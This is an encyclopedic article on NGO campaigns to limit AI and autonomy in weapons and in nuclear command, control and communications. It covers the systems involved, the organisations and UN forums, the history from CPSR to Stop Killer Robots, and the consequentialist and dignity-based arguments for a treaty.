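# Civil society advocacy on AI in nuclear command and control and weapons systems

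## The weapons, the nuclear systems, the campaigns and the UN forums

Since the early 2010s, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have campaigned for international limits on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and automation in armed force. The older and larger part of this work seeks a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners often call "killer robots". A newer part concerns the systems that warn governments of a nuclear attack and carry the order to launch nuclear weapons. Here, campaigners worry mainly that software will shape what leaders believe during the few minutes they have to decide. Many of the same organisations work on both problems, and in both they want people to keep real control over the use of force. However, the two problems involve different systems and are mostly discussed in different diplomatic forums.

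### Autonomous weapons, decision support and drones

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines it in nearly the same words in a June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. The paper adds that the person who activates the weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This is because the weapon strikes when its sensors match a stored description of a target, such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle. Israel's decades-old Harpy is an example. Its operators launch it towards an area, where it circles until it detects the emissions of an air-defence radar and then dives into the source. Nobody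 approves the attack on that particular radar. The definition does not require AI, but AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise and, in the ICRC's view, makes its behaviour much harder to predict.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or options to a person who formally decides. The standard American example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to sift drone and satellite footage. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that military leaders credit Maven with greatly shortening the time needed to find and strike targets, but adds that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Maven does not fire weapons itself; a person reads its output and decides whether to order a strike.

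The crew of a remotely operated drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper flies it from a ground station over a satellite link, watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. A Reaper flown this way is not an autonomous weapon, because the crew chooses the target at the time, even if they are thousands of kilometres away. New software can let a drone finish its attack alone after jamming cuts its radio link. A person has still selected the target if the pilot chose it beforehand and the software only steers the last few hundred metres, but the drone becomes an autonomous weapon if the software looks for a new target.

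The campaigns' treaty proposals concern autonomous weapons, but much of the present alarm is about AI decision-support systems, which fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person makes the final decision. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign coalition, asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons when it addressed the United Nations (UN) in October 2025. In the same speech it pointed to decision-support systems already in use in Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, and said that in some cases they had contributed to immense harm.

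How much a person's final say matters depends on the conditions in which they decide. "Human in the loop" is the rule that a person must act before a weapon is fired. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), Brandon Cortino and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describe this person as the authoritative and morally responsible decision-maker on lethal force. With a human "on the loop", the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. The "in the loop" rule does not specify how much the person must know or how long they must have to decide, so it covers both an officer with twenty seconds to approve a target and one with a day and the raw imagery.

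Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, makes the gap worse. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, associates it particularly with decision-makers under stress. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand the system, judge the particular use and be able to stop it. The United States has criticised the phrase "human in the loop" for a different reason. According to Cortino and Murphy's summary of its submission to a 2024 UN report, it argued that the phrase obscures what autonomy means, since many weapons in common use already operate with minimal human interaction.

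### Nuclear command, control and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, plans and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and to order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. The US system has more than 250 components. It must meet what Cortino and Murphy call an "always/never" requirement, meaning that a presidential launch order must always get through and a weapon must never go off by accident or without presidential authority.

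This account follows the American system because most public information is about it, but other countries' arrangements differ. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe a simpler Chinese system with less Cold War hardware to replace, and an Indian system under a political council chaired by the prime minister. Much of the American system is also secret, and the three researchers say they partly inferred from open sources where AI is or could be in use.

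**Sensors** on satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile. An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to reach its target. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude.

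**Warning assessment** turns these signals into a judgement in four steps, according to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters. Sensors detect and report an event, analysts combine the reports with intelligence, staff check the automated displays by speaking to the sensor sites, and a commander assesses how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America, that commander heads NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command. The process uses two independent sources based on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, so that a fault in one is unlikely to produce the same false alarm in the other.

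Much of this is already automated. Software raises an alert when readings cross preset thresholds, and it calculates trajectories and likely points of impact. AI would combine more kinds of data, and do so faster. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, was taking bids for such a tool, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It is to merge radar, satellite imagery and classified intelligence, and to show new data within five seconds of arrival, ideally two. It must attach confidence scores to its alerts, and the alerts could feed workflows with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or no human involved. The tender covers space and missile threats in general, so it is not proof of automated nuclear warning, though Agahi cites the project as an example of what AI could bring to early warning. Agahi also points out that, even with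 better sensors, software that is good at detecting launches may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a real threat.

**Communications** carry warnings up to leaders and orders down to the forces, over land lines, undersea cables, satellites and relay aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense expects some of these links to work through a nuclear explosion's effects and others to fail for minutes or hours. Saltini and colleagues see a growing role for AI in routing messages over whatever links remain, faster than human operators can. They also note that most of the network serves conventional forces as well, so an enemy may be unable to tell whether an action involving it is conventional or nuclear. Specialists call this problem entanglement.

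**Planning and targeting** happen mostly in peacetime. Planners nominate targets, estimate how well each would withstand a blast, and match weapons to them. The work has long been mathematical. Planners first calculate the probability that a weapon arrives:

probability of arrival = reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences

They then multiply the result by the probability that the weapon does the required damage to get the "damage expectancy". AI would allow "adaptive targeting", in which software keeps generating and re-ranking strike options as new intelligence comes in. Saltini and colleagues expect this to be a secondary use, after warning and decision support. Kimball's concern is the prospect of a stressed president choosing from a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms.

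**The leader's decision** takes place in an emergency conference. Only the president can authorise nuclear use. Advisers brief the president on the chances of achieving military objectives and on the diplomatic and legal implications. The president may also consult allies if there is time. Software at the command centres already helps present options and their consequences.

Official statements place AI close to this stage but give few details. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 for processing data, sharing information and supporting decisions, and said that human judgement would remain the final authority. His successor, Richard Correll, went further in testimony to a House of Representatives panel in March 2026, describing AI as already in use. In a passage quoted by Kimball,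 Correll wrote that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse and interpret vast data streams. But STRATCOM's mission is wider than nuclear warning, and the passage does not identify which nuclear functions rely on AI.

**Transmission and launch** complete the sequence. Once the president has decided, pre-programmed systems help compose an authenticated "emergency action message" for the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submarines underwater. If the ground stations are gone, E-6B aircraft can relay the order and can themselves launch land-based missiles. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, former Pentagon official John Harvey adds another function, lasting control over surviving forces, which a government would need to stop a war as well as to fight one.

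Saltini and colleagues write that the existing American systems process information, suggest options and carry out decisions that humans have authorised, and none of these sources describes software that decides to launch. If this account is right, AI is entering NC3 mainly in the steps before the launch order, and a promise to keep a human in the loop for the order alone would not cover most of its uses.

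### The organisations

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of over 270 groups in more than 70 countries, by its own count in October 2025. It lobbies governments for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch helped found the coalition and supplies much of its legal research. Shortly before the main treaty conference of November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

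The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a pacifist organisation dating from 1915, follows the meetings and publishes reports on them through its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will. The programme's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists two week-long expert sessions, a preparatory committee and the five-day conference itself, which is more than many small foreign ministries can follow closely.

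Separate, mostly older organisations work on nuclear weapons. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which American and Soviet doctors set up in 1980, argues from the medical effects of nuclear war. It launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition behind the 2017 treaty that bans these weapons. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, bring scientists and officials together in private, often from countries whose governments barely speak to each other. The Arms Control Association in Washington, which Kimball directs, is closer to the policy mainstream. It publishes the monthly *Arms Control Today* and spends much of its effort on agreements that nuclear-armed states might accept. Its *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

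Two newer organisations took up the subject out of concern about technology. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, is known for open letters signed by researchers and for *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about swarms of small killer drones. Lex International, a Swiss-based funder, supports work towards international law on high-risk technologies, including autonomous weapons.

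Many of these groups share an approach called humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the suffering they cause. Human Rights Watch has published a joint statement to the UN that sets out the approach's principles, including protecting civilians and involving survivors and NGOs in decisions. Nearly 100 campaigns and organisations support the statement, including Stop Killer Robots, ICAN, IPPNW and the Women's International League.

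The ICRC often appears beside these groups and makes similar demands, but it is a private association under Swiss law to which states have given duties by treaty, rather than an ordinary NGO. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 entitle it to visit prisoners of war, and it has been a permanent observer at the UN General Assembly since 1990. It can do its work only if all sides in a war regard it as neutral, so it words its positions with care. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. It says explicitly that it does not aim to ban them all. During the November 2026 conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

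### The forums

Campaigners on autonomous weapons have worked mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a Geneva treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to the CCW, each covering a particular kind of weapon. Protocol IV banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had adopted them widely, and the ICRC treats this ban as the model for autonomous weapons. A group of government experts can discuss autonomous weapons and draft text, but it needs a mandate from the parties to negotiate a protocol.

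The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. At the midpoint of the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* recorded a clear majority for a treaty. The meeting still ended without a negotiating mandate, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. Talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. The CCW appeals to treaty supporters because the leading military powers belong to it, so any protocol adopted there would at least have passed without their objection. It would still bind only the states that then joined it.

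The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. It decides by majority vote, so no state has a veto, and its texts go to the full Assembly for adoption. The resolutions do not oblige states to change their weapons or policies, but they can request reports, set up consultations and, most importantly for campaigners, open treaty negotiations outside the consensus forums. An Assembly resolution in 2016 opened the way to the nuclear ban treaty in this way. However, states that vote against a negotiation can stay away from it. The committee also deals with AI in nuclear systems. A December 2025 resolution, which Kimball cites, urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems with AI in them will remain under human control.

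The members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) include five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and nearly all the states that have no nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Review conferences, normally held every five years, adopt final documents by consensus. These documents can record political commitments, for instance on AI and launch decisions, but they do not amend the treaty, which would require the approval of all five nuclear-armed members, among others. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

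The parties to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) are broadly sympathetic to the campaigners and can amend the treaty by a two-thirds majority. However, no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty binds none of the governments whose NC3 systems are at issue. The parties can use their meetings to study the risks of AI and increase political pressure on those governments, but they cannot regulate the systems directly.

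NGOs cannot vote or block consensus in any of the four forums. They can generally attend open meetings, speak in the time set aside for them, circulate papers and hold side events. The TPNW gives them the strongest guarantee of access, because it requires the parties to invite relevant NGOs as observers. Elsewhere, access depends more on each meeting's rules and on the goodwill of the states present, which can move the hard bargaining into closed consultations. Campaigners therefore do much of their work outside the formal sessions, where they brief diplomats, suggest wording and track which governments have publicly backed a treaty.

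## How the campaigns began and how they describe the danger

Activists began objecting to computers in nuclear warning systems about thirty years before anyone campaigned against "killer robots". The first were American computer scientists, who argued mainly that the computers would fail. Academics started the campaign against killer robots, but human rights and disarmament organisations soon took it over. Several of these organisations had already helped to ban landmines and cluster munitions. The two movements now share people and organisations but still describe the danger differently.

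### Computer scientists against computerised nuclear war

In 1981 a few researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started an internal mailing list for colleagues worried about nuclear war. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had worked early in his career on SAGE, the computerised American air defence system. Researchers from Stanford joined, and in the summer of 1982 the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, reconstruct CPSR's first decade from archives and interviews. They report that the founders took Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American doctors' group, as their model for using professional expertise to take a moral position.

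CPSR's members debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work, a question Lucy Suchman, one of the founders, raised in 1982. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, preferred the technical argument, and CPSR mostly relied on it in public. In a newspaper advertisement, the group warned that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war".

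In 1983, two government programmes became the group's targets. The Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was President Reagan's plan for an automatic defence against Soviet missiles. CPSR argued that software of that size and complexity would be untrustworthy and impossible to test realistically before a war. David Parnas, a computer scientist on its advisory panel, resigned in 1985 because he thought the programme's goals were unattainable, although he did not share all of CPSR's objections. The Strategic Computing Initiative funded research on artificial intelligence. Its first applications included an autonomous vehicle and a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote in 1984 that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They concluded that nobody should use AI systems for decisions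 where a mistake could be devastating, an argument nuclear campaigners still make.

CPSR also backed a lawsuit by Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford, who sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to have "launch on warning" declared unconstitutional. Launch on warning is the practice of firing missiles in retaliation once sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. It appeals to military planners because the missiles leave before the enemy can destroy them in their silos. The activist magazine Science for the People objected in *'Launch On Warning'* that such a system would leave the decision to machines that routinely produced errors.

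*Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985) is the transcript of the July 1985 appeal hearing in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Johnson limited his complaint to peacetime and to launches made before anyone had conclusively confirmed an attack. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued first that only Congress may declare war, and that a launch on a false warning would start a nuclear war before Congress could meet. She then argued that the president must use his own discretion in waging war and may not delegate it to a computer. Congress could have met the first objection by approving launch on warning, but Brisson told the judges that it could not have met the second.

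John Penrose, for the government, said the question was whether the courts should rule on launch on warning, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision." He argued that the Constitution leaves military affairs to Congress and the president, and that Congress would be funding the system anyway. He also said that a missile from a submarine off Washington might arrive within three minutes, and that still being able to respond could discourage an enemy from trying to kill the country's leaders in a first strike.

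The judges pressed both lawyers. One put Johnson's theory to Penrose more forcefully than Brisson had, saying that if a computer can start a war with no human decision, then installing the computer is the decision to go to war. The judges also asked whether launch on warning actually existed. Brisson answered that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible", and conceded that the complaint might need amending.

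The trial court dismissed Johnson's suit in 1984 because it raised political issues outside the competence of judges. In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds, as the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported. It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts may not give advisory opinions. The ruling therefore did not settle whether a president may hand the launch decision to a machine. It also showed that nuclear command systems are hard to challenge in court, because the evidence a judge would want is usually secret. Johnson had relied on officials' public statements.

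CPSR did not keep up its nuclear work for long after that. Membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and fell to 2,100 by 1991, as the Cold War ended and foundation money ran out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new digital rights group, gave CPSR $275,000 in 1990, but for work on civil liberties online. Jeff Johnson, a board member, protested that world events had not removed the danger of computers in critical military systems. Finn and DuPont conclude that arguments about unreliable software became less persuasive once nuclear war seemed unlikely. CPSR lasted more than thirty years before it dissolved.

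### From four academics to a global coalition

The weapons campaign grew out of a small academic committee. In September 2009 the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield, England. Its founding text, the *Mission Statement* (2009), asked governments to start discussing arms control for military robots. The proposed agenda included prohibiting armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also included "a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons", whether or not a person was steering them.

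The robot campaign was thus concerned with nuclear weapons from the start, but its founders were thinking of the vehicle that carries the bomb, such as an uncrewed aircraft. A majority at a workshop that ICRAC held in Berlin in 2010 went a little further and endorsed a statement that machines must not decide to start a war, which would rule out a fully automatic nuclear launch. The statement also called for a ban on putting nuclear weapons on "new kinds" of autonomous or remotely operated systems. Suchman, by then a professor at Lancaster University, signed it, so at least one founder of CPSR took part in both movements. Neither text deals specifically with software that interprets a warning or advises a president, which is now the main worry.

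ICRAC's founders could attract experts and some press, but they had little political weight. The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), say this changed in 2012–2013, when Human Rights Watch took up the issue. They describe Human Rights Watch and the ICRC as "gatekeepers", organisations so central to humanitarian disarmament that other groups tend to follow their choice of causes. Article 36, a British NGO, had acted earlier. It describes itself in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* as the first NGO to call for a ban, in March 2012.

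Seven organisations agreed to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. By the public launch in London in April 2013, there were nine. They included ICRAC, as well as Pugwash and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which both had long records on nuclear weapons. Mines Action Canada brought experience from the landmine campaign. According to the campaign's *Campaign launch in London*, about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs attended the preparatory conference, and a talking "friendly" robot appeared in Parliament Square for the cameras.

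The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted a treaty from the beginning. In *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), it demanded a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using such weapons. ICRAC's members changed their position to match. They had asked only for talks in 2009, but Sauer (2014) announced in *ICRAC's new mission statement* that they now wanted a binding prohibition "in all circumstances".

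Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until March 2021. In *Passing the Baton*, she recalls that commentators mocked the coalition's name and called its goal unrealistic, while officials, including serving officers, asked what had taken the campaigners so long. Her account may favor her own side, but Rosert and Sauer also report that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with putting the weapons on the UN's agenda.

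### Five ways of describing the danger

Campaigners use **"killer robots"** with the press and the general public. The phrase names a villain, needs no explanation and suits a moral appeal. At the 2013 launch, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013) said that such weapons "should never be built" and called them "repugnant to the public conscience". The coalition has since added "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data on which a machine acts. The drawback of "killer robots" is its association with films. Rosert and Sauer note that news reports routinely carry a picture of the Terminator, and that opponents of a treaty use the phrase's science-fiction feel to dismiss the talks as premature. Journalists had made the association well before the campaign chose its name. Popular Science's *No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space, Pleads New Robot Arms Control Committee* (2009) mentioned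 both *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in reporting ICRAC's founding.

Campaigners mostly describe the danger to diplomats and lawyers as a **loss of human control**. The Berlin signatories spoke of a "nightmare" in which people surrender the conduct of war to armed machines. Article 36 later turned this worry into "meaningful human control", a standard that a treaty could contain. This description does not depend on the weapon's appearance or intelligence, and it can also apply to nuclear command.

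CPSR used the phrase "accidental nuclear war", and the newer technology groups have revived it for a general audience. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* describes how a 46-cent chip caused a false alarm of a Soviet attack. In the institute's short fictional film *Artificial Escalation* (2023), the American and Chinese militaries have built AI into nuclear command, and a confrontation escalates faster than the officials on either side can understand it. The danger in the film is somewhat different. A second sensor may expose a wrong reading from a broken part, but the AI in the film can work as its designers intended and still help to cause a war, because it leaves people too little time to think.

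The warning of **an arms race** appeals to AI researchers and to governments thinking about their own security. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter signed by more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers (Sauer, 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). It warned of a "military AI arms race" and predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap and available to everyone. The institute's film *Slaughterbots* (2017) dramatises this prediction. An executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge, and unknown attackers then use such drones to kill politicians and students. The computer scientist Stuart Russell advised on the film and speaks at the end. The institute was not formally a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but the campaign's guide for campaigners (2020) also wrote of "widespread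 proliferation and arms races".

The largest claim is that these systems threaten human survival. Wareham wrote in 2021 that killer robots were now widely acknowledged as a "serious existential threat to humanity", comparable in urgency to climate change. She did not explain how conventional autonomous weapons could endanger humanity. The danger is clearer for AI in nuclear command, since a false warning or a faster crisis could start a nuclear war. For other weapons, the claim depends on a further step, such as a clash between autonomous forces that draws in nuclear powers. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) is more restrained, comparing the change in warfare to the arrival of air power or the spread of nuclear weapons.

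These descriptions of the danger can undermine one another. Someone who fears an arms race may conclude that their country should win it, and a diplomat who hears warnings of extinction may doubt the more modest and better supported claims about control.

### Whether the descriptions move opinion

Campaigners often cite polls. Rosert and Sauer report growing majorities against autonomous weapons in many countries, mainly because people think the weapons cross a moral line. In a European poll that the coalition publicised in 2019, 73 per cent of respondents supported a ban. Such polls cover the weapons more or less in isolation, so they do not measure whether people would give the same answer if they thought an enemy was building them.

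In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz tested the claim that the public conscience already condemns autonomous weapons. He ran two survey experiments in the United States, varying the circumstances that respondents read about. Americans became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more supportive when the weapons would protect American troops. These results weaken the claim about public conscience. They also complicate the campaigners' description of an arms race, because campaigners offer a rival's progress as a reason to negotiate, while in the experiments it raised support for building the weapons.

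*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, reports a survey experiment on how films influence Americans' attitudes to "killer robots". People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation could arise because people who already distrust such machines enjoy films about them. Young and Carpenter also reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking for their views, which strengthened opposition chiefly among people who knew the genre well. This suggests that Terminator imagery does campaigners less harm with the public than critics fear, but it may mostly reinforce the views of people who already oppose the weapons.

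Neither study measured the views of diplomats, who would have to negotiate. The experiments also did not cover AI in nuclear warning or launch decisions, so they give little indication of how people respond to a film like *Artificial Escalation*.

### The landmine model and its critics

Wareham writes that the founders were confident in their "tried and tested methodology". Their model was the landmine campaign of the 1990s, in which NGOs gathered data from field hospitals, showed photographs of people who had lost limbs, and publicly shamed governments that resisted a ban. The CCW, which works by consensus, produced only weak restrictions, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere. They finished the Ottawa treaty in fourteen months, without China, India or Russia. Campaigners followed a similar path to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008, and the coalition told its members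 in the 2020 guide that "We've been there before".

Rosert and Sauer think that the campaign copied this model too closely, though they share its aim of a binding treaty and Sauer is a member of ICRAC. They compare autonomous weapons with landmines and blinding lasers, and find that the usual methods of lobbying, educating diplomats and building coalitions carry over well, but that the nature of autonomous weapons causes problems for the model.

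Unlike a landmine, which anyone can recognise and which leaves a characteristic injury, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It can vary from one task to the next, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like a piloted one. A person it kills has the same wounds as the victim of any other missile. When Rosert and Sauer wrote, campaigners therefore had no pictures of victims to show and no clear line between the weapons they wanted to ban and the rest. The comparison with blinding lasers also carries a warning about timing, because in the 1970s governments treated these lasers as one of several "future weapons" and felt no urgency about them. Governments banned them only after the ICRC had spent years holding expert meetings and had focused on blindness, an injury everyone could imagine.

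Their objection to the legal message is more serious. Early campaign material relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an earlier article by Rosert and Sauer, points out that, by that reasoning, a weapon that can tell them apart becomes acceptable. CPSR had taken a similar risk when it rested its case on the limits of computers. A machine's makers can answer the argument that it performs badly by improving it, but no improvement answers the argument that no machine should make the decision. The campaigns thus faced the question Suchman had raised in a different setting in 1982.

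Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners put human dignity first and seek a positive duty to keep meaningful human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also want campaigners to stay in the CCW and press it to decide by majority vote, which the convention itself does not forbid. They saw too little support for a move to another forum, since only 30 CCW parties backed a ban in 2020 and no state had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines.

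Campaigners have answered the substance of this criticism without addressing Rosert and Sauer directly. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that campaigners were already moving in the same direction on the shape of the treaty. The coalition's proposal, developed with the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, covers every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data rather than by human input. Defining weapons by what they do avoids much of the problem of identifying them by appearance, but an inspector may still be unable to tell which mode a drone was in when it attacked.

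The campaigners say they borrow selectively from earlier treaties. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* grants that no single earlier treaty is a sufficient model, but argues that writing the law from scratch would needlessly slow the negotiations. The campaigners disagree with Rosert and Sauer about the negotiating forum. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch (2022) said there was "ample precedent" for an alternative process and called it viable and desirable.

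Events since 2020 have helped the campaigners on this last point. A clear majority at the CCW conference of November 2026 favoured a binding treaty, but the consensus rule kept them from opening negotiations. Majority voting in the CCW would have removed that obstacle, but states that benefit from a veto have little reason to give it up. Rosert and Sauer's other condition, that a new norm needs the support of influential governments as well as numbers, is harder to meet, since the United States and Russia both opposed a mandate. A treaty made elsewhere could still put pressure on them, as the landmine treaty has on states outside it.

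## The humanitarian argument and the reply that autonomy can spare civilians

Campaigners usually argue both that autonomous weapons will hurt more people and that a machine should not choose whom to kill, however well it chooses. Rosert and Sauer advise putting human dignity first, which gives priority to the second argument. Governments that oppose a treaty mostly respond to the argument about harm.

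### The argument from consequences

The argument about harm has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Weapons that select their own targets will harm more civilians than weapons that people control closely.
2. Governments should prohibit or restrict weapons that add to civilian harm.
3. They should therefore prohibit the most dangerous autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

Few governments would openly reject the second premise, so most of the dispute is about the first, which is a forecast. Campaigners support it mainly by citing the risk of mistaken identity. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) lists weight, heat and sound among the proxies a weapon might use to recognise a person. Fighters in many current wars wear no uniform, so a soldier often must judge from behaviour whether someone is hostile. Human Rights Watch doubts that software will ever interpret such behaviour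 as well as a person does.

Part of the evidence comes from decision-support systems that already identify targets. Some locate people through their mobile phones, but cell tower signals give only a rough position and cannot show who is carrying the phone. Others search a population for people who share characteristics with known fighters.

The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender. The systems' error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20 per cent in one system and above 34 per cent in the other two. A weapon trained on military records might treat young men as fighters because most past fighters were young men. Guessing gender is very different from identifying a combatant, and developers can correct a gap once they know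 about it. Still, the test shows that a system can perform well on average and badly for a particular group.

Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use these weapons too. An officer can talk to a suspect and calm the situation. A person facing an armed robot may not know how to behave, and the robot may mistake their fear for a threat.

Campaigners also worry about speed. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) warns that armies are trying to fight at a pace "beyond human cognition". It predicts that this will cause unwanted escalation and make political leaders more willing to use force. The ICRC adds that autonomous weapons will spread, like any other weapon, and that armed groups and criminal organisations will use them unlawfully. If so, the weapons' record when used by a careful army will be a poor guide to the harm they do overall.

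### The argument from dignity

The argument from dignity reaches a similar conclusion without a forecast:

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless someone who understands the value of a human life has decided on the killing.
2. An autonomous weapon kills without such a decision.
3. It is therefore wrong to kill people with an autonomous weapon, even if it identifies them correctly.

Stop Killer Robots calls this wrong "digital dehumanisation" and says that killer robots would process people rather than see them. The term also covers civilian technology such as facial recognition. The campaign's *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* places death by autonomous weapon at the severe end of a scale.

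Much of the reasoning goes back to Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings. In 2013 he wrote that a human being has to make the decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He argued that delegating the decision removes a moment of deliberation when there is time for one. Human Rights Watch adds that the developers of an autonomous weapon decide what counts as a target long before the attack, when no particular life is at stake, and that nobody considers the victim when the weapon fires. It says this objection would hold even if the weapon never made a mistake.

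This argument applies to soldiers as well as civilians. A weapon that killed only enemy fighters would spare civilians but still violate human dignity. That helps to explain why campaigners want to prohibit weapons that target people while accepting some that shoot down missiles. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) names three linked concerns: loss of human agency, diffusion of moral responsibility and loss of dignity. It suggests that together these might rule out weapons aimed at people, and might also limit attacks on objects, depending on the danger to anyone inside or nearby.

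Older weapons complicate the argument, because an artillery crew that shells a map square does not consider its victims as individuals either. Human Rights Watch can answer that a person decided to fire and has to live with the result, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area has also decided to attack. The argument is therefore strongest where the commander knows least about whom the weapon may strike, and weaker for a weapon that searches one empty stretch of road for ten minutes.

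The argument also applies to decision-support systems. In its submission, Stop Killer Robots cites reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza barely checked the human targets that software suggested. A person formally approved those strikes, but the coalition sees little moral difference between them and autonomous strikes.

### The nuclear version

The humanitarian case against nuclear weapons is almost entirely about their consequences. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the subject in Oslo (March 2013), Nayarit (February 2014) and Vienna (December 2014). Diplomats who were used to debating deterrence heard doctors, relief agencies and climate scientists describe what a nuclear explosion does. The Norwegian chair concluded that no state or international body was likely to be able to respond adequately to the immediate emergency. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT skipped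 Oslo and Nayarit, but the United States and the United Kingdom attended in Vienna. The conferences helped build support for the 2017 ban treaty.

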